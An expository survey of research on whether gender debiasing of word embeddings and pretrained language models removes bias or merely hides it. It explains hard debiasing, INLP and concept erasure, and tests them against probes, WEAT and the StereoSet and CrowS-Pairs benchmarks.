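# Whether debiasing removes bias from language models or hides it

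## What debiasing does and when a bias counts as hidden

Debiasing means changing a language model, its training data or its outputs to weaken associations between social groups and particular jobs, traits or kinds of conduct. Language models learn these associations, along with grammar and facts, from text that people wrote. Bias, in this sense, is a systematic association that a model makes without justification from the text it is processing. For example, a model is biased if it treats "the nurse" as a woman when nothing in the passage establishes the nurse's gender, but not if it treats "my mother" as a woman.

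Much of the field's vocabulary, along with its central dispute, comes from work in the 2010s on word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's chat models. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two well-known debiasing methods for embeddings and concluded that they mostly hid the bias. Whether that conclusion is right, and whether it holds for later models, depends a good deal on what one measures.

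### Word embeddings and the gender direction

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, a vector. A training program computes the numbers from the company that the word keeps in a large body of text, so words that turn up in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

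Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If every vector has length 1, as we assume below, the cosine is u · v.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the word with the nearest vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the method returned "homemaker".

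This famous example is weaker than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard code excludes every word in the question from the possible answers. When they lifted that rule, the answer was "computer_programmer", so "homemaker" was only the nearest word left after the code had excluded the unbiased answer.

A measurement that doesn't involve analogies gives better evidence. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction in the space, called the gender direction. A word's projection onto it, w · (she − he), is positive if the word leans towards "she" and negative if it leans towards "he". The 2016 method and much of the later work define a word's bias as this projection. Among occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper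 and protege at the "he" end. The projections correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and at 0.81 with the projections in a second embedding, trained on web pages by a different algorithm. The projections also reflect more than how often words occur together, since "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man" even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse".

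Debiasing is meant to keep the gender of words like "mother", "queen" and "waitress", which are gendered by definition, and remove it from words like "nurse", which are gendered only by stereotype. Someone therefore has to decide which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words with the help of dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective. "Nursing", for example, can mean a gender-neutral profession or breastfeeding, and the embedding has a single vector for both.

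### Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe

The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues built on this geometry, hard debiasing, edits a finished embedding in three steps.

The method begins with ten gendered pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. The differences between the paired words' vectors are not quite parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("man the station"). The method therefore takes the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for most of their variation. This direction, scaled to length 1, is called g.

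Next, the method replaces the vector of each neutral word w by

w − (w · g) g

and rescales the result to length 1. The subtraction removes exactly the part of the vector that lies along g. "Nurse" now has a projection of zero.

Finally, the method adjusts gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the same coordinates except along g, where it places them at equal distances on either side of zero. Every neutral word is then equally close to both, so "babysit" is no nearer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The edit also discards a little useful information, because "grandfather" has a verb sense that "grandmother" lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and the edited vectors lose that distinction.

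The edit worked by the paper's own tests. A program generated the 150 best "she–he" analogies from the embedding before and after the edit, and ten crowd workers judged each one. The share that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

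A zero projection only confirms that the subtraction was done correctly, because the formula forces the projection to zero whatever else the vectors contain. The subtraction is also small. Across 327 occupation words, the average size of the cosine with g was 0.08 before debiasing. If two occupations both lean towards "she" by that amount and have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, their similarity after the edit is (0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or about 0.497, so they remain almost as close as before.

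Bolukbasi and colleagues recognized this difficulty and called it indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of the three words is gendered by definition. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", so the part along g is substantial for strongly stereotyped words. After hard debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations nearest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is illegitimate, and offered this as a promising example rather than a measurement. Gonen and Goldberg's objection begins with the point that stereotyped words can still cluster together if most pairs of words keep their old similarity.

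*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed GN-GloVe. This method changes the training itself to push gender into one reserved coordinate and keep the other coordinates of neutral words perpendicular to the gender direction. A user can then drop the reserved coordinate and use the rest.

### Association tests and probes

Any check on these methods needs a measure other than the one they were built to lower. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test. In the human version, people sort words under time pressure, and faster responses to a pairing suggest that they associate the two ideas. WEAT puts cosine similarity in place of speed. For one word w and two sets of words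 A and B, the score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If A holds career words and B holds family words, a positive score means that w is closer to the career words than to the family words. The full test compares two groups of words, such as men's names and women's names. It divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups, giving an effect size with a maximum of 2. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the work, reported an effect size of 1.81 for men's names with career and women's names with family.

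The same draft reports that, across 50 occupations, a score closely related to WEAT correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Embeddings therefore record something true about the labour market. The association becomes a bias when it is used in a case that the statistic does not settle. Most nurses are women, for example, but that does not establish the sex of the nurse in a given sentence, or whether a particular applicant would make a good nurse.

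Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) note in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that WEAT results change with the choice of word lists and with how often the words appear in the training text. A low score on one set of lists is therefore weak evidence that the association is gone.

The move to pretrained models made bias harder to measure. A pretrained model is a network that has learned from large amounts of text, usually by predicting missing or following words, and that nobody has yet adapted to a task. It computes a new vector, called a representation, each time a word occurs. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about withdrawing money and another in a sentence about a river. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in three early pretrained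 models, even the best single vector for a word explained on average less than 5% of the variation in that word's representations. Debiasing therefore has no single vector for "nurse" to correct. Testers also have to decide which sentences to put the word in, and versions of WEAT for such models use bare templates like "this is a nurse".

The more flexible tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, runs labelled examples through it, collects the vectors, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the others. If the probe predicts gender well above chance on words it has not seen, information about gender can be recovered from the representations.

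If a probe can predict a property from a model's representations, that does not mean the model uses the property. The probe is trained separately from the model, and Belinkov describes experiments in which probes learned to predict a property that was of no use for the model's own task. A powerful probe may also memorize its training examples, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. One control is to shuffle the labels at random and measure the probe's accuracy on them. The gap between the two accuracies is more informative than the original accuracy alone. A probe's failure does not prove that the property is absent, since another kind of classifier might detect it.

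### Encoded and expressed bias

WEAT and probes both test for encoded bias, which is bias in a model's representations. Expressed bias is bias in what a system produces or decides. A hiring classifier that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men expresses a bias, regardless of what its vectors encode.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems trained on them. They raised and lowered the bias in English and Spanish embeddings, then used them to train systems to detect hate speech and, in English only, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between the embeddings' WEAT scores and gaps in the systems' performance between groups, and in some conditions the correlation was negative. Probes seem to predict behavior better than WEAT does, though perhaps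 not by as much as first appeared. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation between probe results and expressed bias vanished (r² = 0.025) when the probe was run on a different dataset from the one used to measure behavior.

The clearest view of the two coming apart is in Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, that is, trained it further on a smaller set of examples, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation they took the gap between how often the model correctly recognized women and men, and correlated those gaps with the share of women in the occupation. The ordinary model scored 0.76, a strongly stereotyped pattern. The team then tried two ways of debiasing the training data:

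| Training data | Gender readable by the probe (higher = more) | Stereotyped pattern in predictions | Same, after retraining the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women in each occupation | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the numbers of men and women greatly improved the predictions but made no statistically significant difference to how much gender the probe could detect. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns representations into an answer, most of the stereotyped pattern came back. They call this superficial debiasing. Deleting names and gendered words greatly reduced how much gender the probe could detect but hardly changed the pattern in the predictions.

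Some methods are designed to leave the bias in a model's representations unchanged. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares five techniques, including Self-Debias, which prompts a model to write something discriminatory and then reduces the probability of the words that this prompt made likely. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that removing information can even backfire, as when training models as assistants makes them less likely to represent race.

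### Three questions to ask of a debiased model

A claim that someone has debiased a model can therefore mean several things, and it helps to ask separately:

1. Did the score that the method targets fall?
2. Can a probe or another test still recover the association from the representations?
3. Did the model's behavior in use change?

A bias is hidden, whether or not anyone intended to hide it, when the targeted score has fallen but a different test still detects the association in the representations or in behavior. If the score never fell, the method failed and the bias is not hidden. If the association is still recoverable but behavior has improved, the improvement is real for the current system. However, someone who reuses the model and retrains part of it may bring the old pattern back, as happened with the balanced biographies.

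The definition also requires that the recovered information be a stereotype. If a biography contains the word "she", a probe that recovers the subject's gender from the representation has found a fact about the person rather than a stereotype. Orgad and colleagues came closer to testing for stereotypes in their pronoun task. They masked the pronouns, labelled each profession with its stereotypical gender, and tested the probe on professions that were not in its training data. Success on this task is much harder to explain as knowledge that a debiased model should keep.

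## Testing whether the bias can be recovered

An invented example shows how an association can outlast the removal of the gender direction. Suppose that an embedding has only three coordinates, for gender, care and machinery, and that a negative number in the first means that a word leans towards "she". Three of its words are:

- nurse = (−0.4, 0.9, 0.1)
- receptionist = (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2)
- captain = (0.4, 0.1, 0.9)

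Setting the first coordinate to zero for all three words is a simple example of hard debiasing. Checking that coordinate afterwards will show no bias, but the similarities between the words hardly change. The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" stays at 0.99, and the cosine between "nurse" and "captain" rises only from 0.02 to 0.22. Sorting the words by whether their care value exceeds their machinery value recovers the original groups, with "nurse" and "receptionist" in one and "captain" in the other.

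The example works because care and machinery line up with gender in it. Whether anything similar happens in real embeddings is an empirical question.

### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word with its original bias, which they defined as its projection on the gender direction before debiasing, so that debiasing could not change the label. They then left out words that are gendered by definition and tried to recover the labels of the rest from the debiased vectors. The "before" figures for hard debiasing come from the same embedding without the edit, and those for GN-GloVe come from an ordinary embedding trained on the same text with GloVe, the algorithm that GN-GloVe modifies.

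One test used k-means, a program that groups nearby points without seeing their labels, to split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. If the vectors had kept no trace of gender, the clusters would have matched the male and female labels about half the time.

In another test, a classifier learned to predict a word's gender label from its vector. The test used the 5,000 most biased words, half from each gender. The classifier trained on 1,000 of them, picked at random, and was tested on the other 4,000. It could draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

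"Lipstick on a Pig" also tests whether a word's neighbors reveal its original bias. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but its nearest neighbors can still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The paper therefore measures the share of originally male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbors and correlates that share with the word's own original bias. It repeats this for a list of professions.

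| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | GN-GloVe, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbors with original bias | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747, 0.606 | 0.820, 0.792 |

Finally, Gonen and Goldberg ran three WEAT tests with first names such as Amy and John, because both methods already deal well with words like "girl" and "her". Women's names were still associated with family rather than career, and with the arts rather than mathematics or science. All six results (three tests on two embeddings) were statistically significant, though the arts and science result for hard debiasing was only barely so (p = 0.0467). They reported p-values but not effect sizes, so the tests show that an association remained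 but not how much it had shrunk.

Every score in the table fell, most of them only slightly. The clustering and classifier tests somewhat overstate how much bias can be recovered, because they use only words with strong original bias. The 5,000 words make up about 19% of the vocabulary tested for hard debiasing and about 10% of the vocabulary for GN-GloVe, so the tests of the two methods were not quite the same. The result for professions is stronger evidence, because those words were not chosen for extreme bias.

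Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned these leftover associations as indirect bias, but criticized the earlier paper for treating them mostly as a nuance, not measuring their extent before and after debiasing, and offering no remedy. They argued that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it, so a method that targets the direction mostly removes the means of measuring the association.

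### Removing many directions

If removing one direction is not enough, a program can find more to remove. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, proposed a method of this kind called Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP).

INLP starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. With two classes, the classifier relies on a single direction, w. INLP subtracts each vector's component along w, as hard debiasing does with the gender direction, except that w is learned from data. The classifier can no longer predict gender from the new vectors. INLP then trains another classifier on them, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

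Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, brought accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as she–he and woman–man left it at 80.7%.

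However, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. This could happen if, for example, male-biased words lay at both ends of some coordinate and female-biased words lay in the middle. No single cut-off would separate the two groups, so a linear classifier would fail, but the rule "far from the middle means male" would work perfectly. INLP cannot detect such a pattern, and the INLP paper states that the method protects only against linear classifiers.

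*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed, as Ravfogel and colleagues summarize it, that debiasing by projection works in theory if it removes all the relevant directions. This is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's findings, because hard debiasing removes only one direction. But the condition is hard to meet. Removing ten sensibly guessed directions did not come close, and even when linear classifiers can no longer recover the bias, a nonlinear one may.

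INLP did better than the earlier methods on most of the 2019 tests. The match between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, where 0% means that the clusters are unrelated to gender. None of the three WEAT results was still significant. Bias by neighbors mostly remained, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction between the average male-biased vector and the average female-biased one. This single projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a drop that took INLP 14 rounds, though a neural network still reached 81.6%. When they followed it with 34 projections along random directions, WEAT scores improved about as much as they had under INLP. INLP's later gains on WEAT therefore seem to come from removing dimensions in general, and are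 poor evidence that it had found subtler forms of gender bias.

Results for INLP also conflict. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that the type of classifier used in the 2019 paper performed at chance after INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, used the same training and test words and found that a classifier of this type still reached 94.4% accuracy. They also found that all three WEAT associations remained significant after INLP. Different settings may explain the disagreement, but the successful classifier is the stronger evidence. The method proposed in *Shielded Representations*, which repeats the INLP procedure with small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.9%.

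### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Research on removing an attribute from representations is now called concept erasure. A 2023 method called LEACE solves the linear version of the problem, as it provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 2026). The nonlinear version has been much harder, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described it as "largely an open problem".

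Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on three datasets, one of them the occupation biographies that Orgad and colleagues used, with gender as the attribute to erase. Even after the best earlier method, probes recovered the attribute with an accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance.

Their own method, Obliviator, trains a network to transform the vectors so that a general measure of statistical dependence between vector and gender goes to zero. With a suitable choice of functions, this measure is zero only if the two are independent, so it covers curved patterns as well as straight ones. Other terms in the training objective reward the network for keeping the rest of the information. After Obliviator was applied, probes performed close to chance on all three datasets.

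Erasing gender information also makes occupation predictions less accurate. Simai and colleagues compared methods on representations from BERT, an early pretrained model, after erasure had reduced probes' accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%. That is nearly chance, since 53.7% of the biographies were written by or about men. With Obliviator, occupation accuracy was about 56%, or 61% when the method could use occupation labels during erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues had obtained 80.9% with a simple classifier on unedited BERT vectors, while always answering "professor" would be right about 30% of the time.

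Simai and colleagues' method kept about 74% at the same level of erasure. It compresses each vector into a code, and a second network then rebuilds the original vector from the code and the person's gender. Since the second network receives gender separately, the code does not need to contain it, and a penalty on dependence between the code and gender pushes it out. Simai and colleagues prove that this removes gender completely if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, but actual training guarantees neither condition.

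As of late 2026, researchers can reduce nonlinear recovery to near chance on standard datasets, with moderate drawbacks. Confidence in this result depends on the probes used. Akbari and colleagues describe a case in which neural-network probes performed at chance on vectors from a simplified version of their method, while a different classifier reached about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, those also reached about 80%, which showed that the gender information was still present and the networks had been hard to train. Akbari and colleagues therefore ran ten probes of two kinds on each result and reported the highest accuracy.

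A person who knows what edit a developer made may also be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on toxic language. After an edit that gives the vectors for toxic and non-toxic text the same average and spread, a new probe detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the untouched vectors. Reversing the edit mathematically raised accuracy to 84.9%. The edit that Simai and colleagues designed themselves has no exact inverse, because it compresses each vector into a smaller code.

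### Whether recoverable information is bias

All of these experiments measure whether gender can be predicted from a vector. Concluding that the vector is therefore still biased is a further step, and there are two serious objections to it.

Words can be close in an embedding because they are alike in meaning. Nurses and receptionists both look after people who come in needing something, so even an embedding with no gender bias should put the two words fairly close together. Ravfogel and colleagues make a related point about their own result for neighbors. "Chemist" may still count as male-biased only because it is near other scientific words that were biased towards "he" before debiasing, and it should be near those words.

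This objection is strong against the 2019 tests, because none of them holds meaning fixed. When men and women do different jobs, any representation that distinguishes the jobs will also predict gender to some extent. Orgad and colleagues note that women make up 15% of the software engineers in the training biographies, so someone who learns only that a biography describes a software engineer can guess "man" and be right 85% of the time. Any method that makes vectors fully independent of gender in such data must therefore remove some information about occupation, though the loss may be small. When Akbari and colleagues used vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek, and gave their method the occupation labels, full erasure reduced accuracy only slightly.

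Gonen and Goldberg would reply that an innocent origin does not make an association harmless. They were less worried about the distance between "nurse" and "she" than about a program that screens résumés. If such a program learns from biased past decisions to favor men, it can learn to favor words that men tend to use, and then generalize to nearby words in the embedding space, without ever seeing the applicant's gender. I think this is right, but it shows only that such bias is possible.

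The other objection is that a system may never use the information that remains. A linear classifier, for example, cannot use information that only a nonlinear one can read. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to BERT vectors of the biographies, the erasure was incomplete, but the typical gap between men and women in correct predictions still fell considerably, from 0.184 to 0.095. Occupation accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

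Orgad and colleagues provide both the strongest evidence for this objection and the best answer to it. In one experiment they left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a final layer on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The model's representations therefore still contained all their gender information. But the final layer learned to make little use of it, so the correlation between the gender gaps and women's share of each occupation was only 0.15, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

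The debiasing described earlier was superficial. In the model fine-tuned on balanced biographies, retraining the last layer on the original, unbalanced data raised the correlation from 0.32 back up to 0.70. Two other measures of bias also returned most or all of the way to their original levels. Before retraining, a probe's results barely predicted the correlation (R² = 0.05), but afterwards they predicted it moderately well (R² = 0.30). Recoverable gender therefore predicted how a model would behave after reuse better than how it already behaved.

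Retraining did not restore every measure of bias. One measure, sufficiency, compares the true occupations of the women whom the model assigns to an occupation with those of everyone it assigns there. Balancing reduced this gap from 9.45 to 1.22, and after retraining it was still only 1.32. A probe found the least gender information in the model trained without names and gendered words, but after retraining that model's correlation was as high as the balanced model's, perhaps because the remaining words about jobs and interests were enough to restore it.

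The balancing method also matters. The successful version discarded biographies from the larger group until the groups were equal in size. Repeating biographies from the smaller group instead left the correlation at 0.73 and roughly doubled the probe's score for gender.

The improvement lasted better in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped, which reduced the gap in performance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Retraining the last layer on the original data raised the gap to 3.7, still well below the 6.1 of a model without debiasing. When they also removed names, the gap after retraining was 2.9.

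Gonen and Goldberg advise against trusting debiasing methods, but Orgad and colleagues consider the methods they studied usable with care. Their main caution is that anyone who reuses a debiased model for a new task should inspect its representations first.

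## Checking whether a better benchmark score means less bias

Many papers on debiasing pretrained models report benchmark scores instead of probe results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare methods directly. Meade and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first large such comparison. They applied five debiasing techniques to four pretrained models, targeting gender, racial and religious bias. Three of the models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) learn by filling in masked words, while GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word.

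### Five techniques and three benchmarks

- Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped, such as "she" for "he" or "mosque" for "church", and trains the model further on the enlarged text.
- Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The debiasing version raises the dropout rate in an extra round of training, in the hope of disrupting unwanted associations between words.
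- INLP here removes the directions that linear classifiers use to tell whether a sentence contains male words, female words or neither.
- SentenceDebias extends hard debiasing to sentences. It takes real sentences containing gendered words, makes a gender-swapped copy of each, finds the main directions in which their representations vary, and subtracts those directions from the model's sentence representations.
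- Self-Debias works while the model is producing text, and lowers the probability of words that become likely after a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender".

The first benchmark, SEAT, is WEAT for sentences. It puts words into templates and might test whether the representation of "this is a woman" is closer to that of "this is a family" than to that of "this is an office". An effect size of 0 means no measured association.

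StereoSet gives the model an incomplete sentence such as "our housekeeper is ___" and three completions, "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) and "computer" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, so the target is 50. The language modeling score is the percentage on which it ranks a meaningful completion above the unrelated one.

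CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" instead of "trailers". Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, and the target is again 50.

### Inconsistent gains

A technique that worked for one kind of bias often failed for another. On CrowS-Pairs, INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 57.25 to 51.15, close to the target, but raised its race score from 62.33 to 67.96. Data augmentation, which seems the most direct remedy, raised GPT-2's StereoSet gender score from 62.65 to 64.02.

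The benchmarks also gave conflicting results for the same model. Data augmentation slightly improved BERT's gender scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but raised its average SEAT effect size from 0.620 to 0.722, which indicates more bias. SEAT showed no statistically significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, even though that model assigned a higher probability to the stereotype on 62.65% of StereoSet's gender items. Meade and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt SEAT.

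Some of the variation is probably noise. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items on religion, so a model that chose at random would score between about 40 and 60 in 19 tests out of 20. But noise is unlikely to explain why GPT-2's religion score fell from 62.86 to 35.24 after SentenceDebias was applied. The edited model chose the anti-stereotype more often than the original had chosen the stereotype.

### How a worse model can get a better score

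A model that picks at random between the stereotype and the anti-stereotype will score 50 on average, which is perfect. A debiasing method can therefore improve the score simply by damaging the model. To check for this, Meade and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 30 words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 30. Lower is better. The results for GPT-2, after debiasing for gender, were:

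| Version of GPT-2 | StereoSet, gender (target 50) | CrowS-Pairs, gender (target 50) | Perplexity | Language modeling score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Data augmentation | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Dropout | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| INLP | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

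SentenceDebias produced the largest improvement on StereoSet and also more than doubled the perplexity.

A rough calculation suggests how much of a gain could come from damage alone. If a damaged model guesses at random on some share of the items and answers the rest as before, both of its StereoSet scores will move towards 50. Data augmentation lowered ALBERT's language modeling score from 89.77 to 77.11, about the drop that guessing on a third of the items would cause. That much guessing would also lower the gender stereotype score from 59.93 to about 56.8. The actual score was 55.85, so damage could account for most of the improvement.

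By the same calculation, random guessing does not fully explain SentenceDebias's gain. GPT-2 would have had to guess on about half the items to reach 56.05, and its language modeling score would then have dropped to about 70. The actual score was 87.4. The gain is still hard to interpret, because a damaged model may lose the fine distinction between two sensible completions before it loses the obvious one between a sensible completion and "computer".

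Data augmentation improved BERT's perplexity from 4.47 to 4.10, and dropout improved it to 4.20. (This is a substitute for standard perplexity, because BERT fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word.) Meade and colleagues suggest that the extra training on Wikipedia may be responsible. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, and both debiased versions did slightly worse on StereoSet's language modeling score.

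Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, changed little for most models. The main exception was ALBERT with dropout, which fell from 79.10 to 73.44. But GLUE is a poor check for damage, because researchers usually fine-tune the model on each task first, which can restore what debiasing removed. For example, GPT-2 with SentenceDebias lost only 0.4 points on GLUE despite its much higher perplexity.

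Meade and colleagues rated Self-Debias the strongest technique. It improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores of BERT and GPT-2 for all three kinds of bias, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity only slightly. It did less well on ALBERT, where both gender scores moved away from 50. It may also harm language modeling more in larger models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same implementation to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, and the language modeling scores fell by 33 and 36 points, to just under 60, on a scale where guessing would give 50.

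Meade and colleagues could not test Self-Debias with SEAT because Self-Debias leaves the model's representations unchanged. A company that used those representations in a résumé classifier would not benefit from the method, although someone who only wanted less stereotyped text might.

The survey gives good reason to doubt many reported gains, but it doesn't test for hidden bias because it includes no probes. Meade and colleagues also warn that these benchmarks can detect bias but can't show that a model has none. A score of 50 is an average, so a model could reach it by strongly favoring stereotypes about some groups and strongly rejecting them about others.

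### Comparing benchmarks with a probe and with decisions

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compares results from benchmarks, a probe and real classification tasks. It tests larger versions of BERT and ALBERT with three debiasing methods: data augmentation, SentenceDebias and Context-Debias. Context-Debias retrains a model so that its representations of words like "nurse" and "doctor" become perpendicular to those of words like "she" and "he".

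Their two bias measures were a version of SEAT and the log probability bias score. The second uses sentences like "___ is a doctor" and measures how much the job changes the probability of "she" in the blank compared with "he", after correcting for how likely each pronoun was to begin with.

Their probe learned to separate words that are mostly gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "king", and was then tested on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The sentences containing the stereotyped words had no gendered words in them. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The results for BERT-large were:

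| Version of BERT-large | SEAT effect size | Log probability bias score | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | Gap in true positive rates | Change when gender is swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Data augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

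Context-Debias looks successful and SentenceDebias looks useless on SEAT, but the log probability score gives the opposite result. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing which measure to report.

The probe could still detect stereotyped gender after every method. On ALBERT-large, its accuracy was 0.83 before debiasing, 0.82 after SentenceDebias and 0.63 after each of the other two methods. SentenceDebias did make the probe much less confident. Its predicted probabilities were on average 0.02 away from an even split, compared with 0.33 before. But a classifier trained on these representations can learn to amplify a signal that is weak but usually correct.

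This is better evidence of stereotyping than the 2019 clustering tests. A probe trained only on words like "mother" and "king" has to use something that stereotyped words share with gendered ones, so it cannot succeed merely because "nurse" and "receptionist" are similar jobs. The word lists weaken the result a little, because the supposedly male words include "tailor", "governor" and "lion", and "maid" appears in both the female training and test lists.

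The last two columns of the table show results for predicting occupations from biographies. The gap in true positive rates is again the difference between how often the system correctly identifies women's occupations and men's. None of the three methods changed this gap by more than 0.005, which is smaller than the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, SentenceDebias raised BERT-large's gap from 0.044 to 0.074.

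SentenceDebias did improve counterfactual fairness, which Tokpo and colleagues measured by swapping the gendered words in a test biography and recording how much the predicted probability changed. The average change fell from 0.051 to 0.007. These two results are compatible. Removing the gender directions from the sentence representation makes the system's predictions nearly the same for "she" and "he", but men's and women's biographies also differ on average in other words, which the swap leaves in place.

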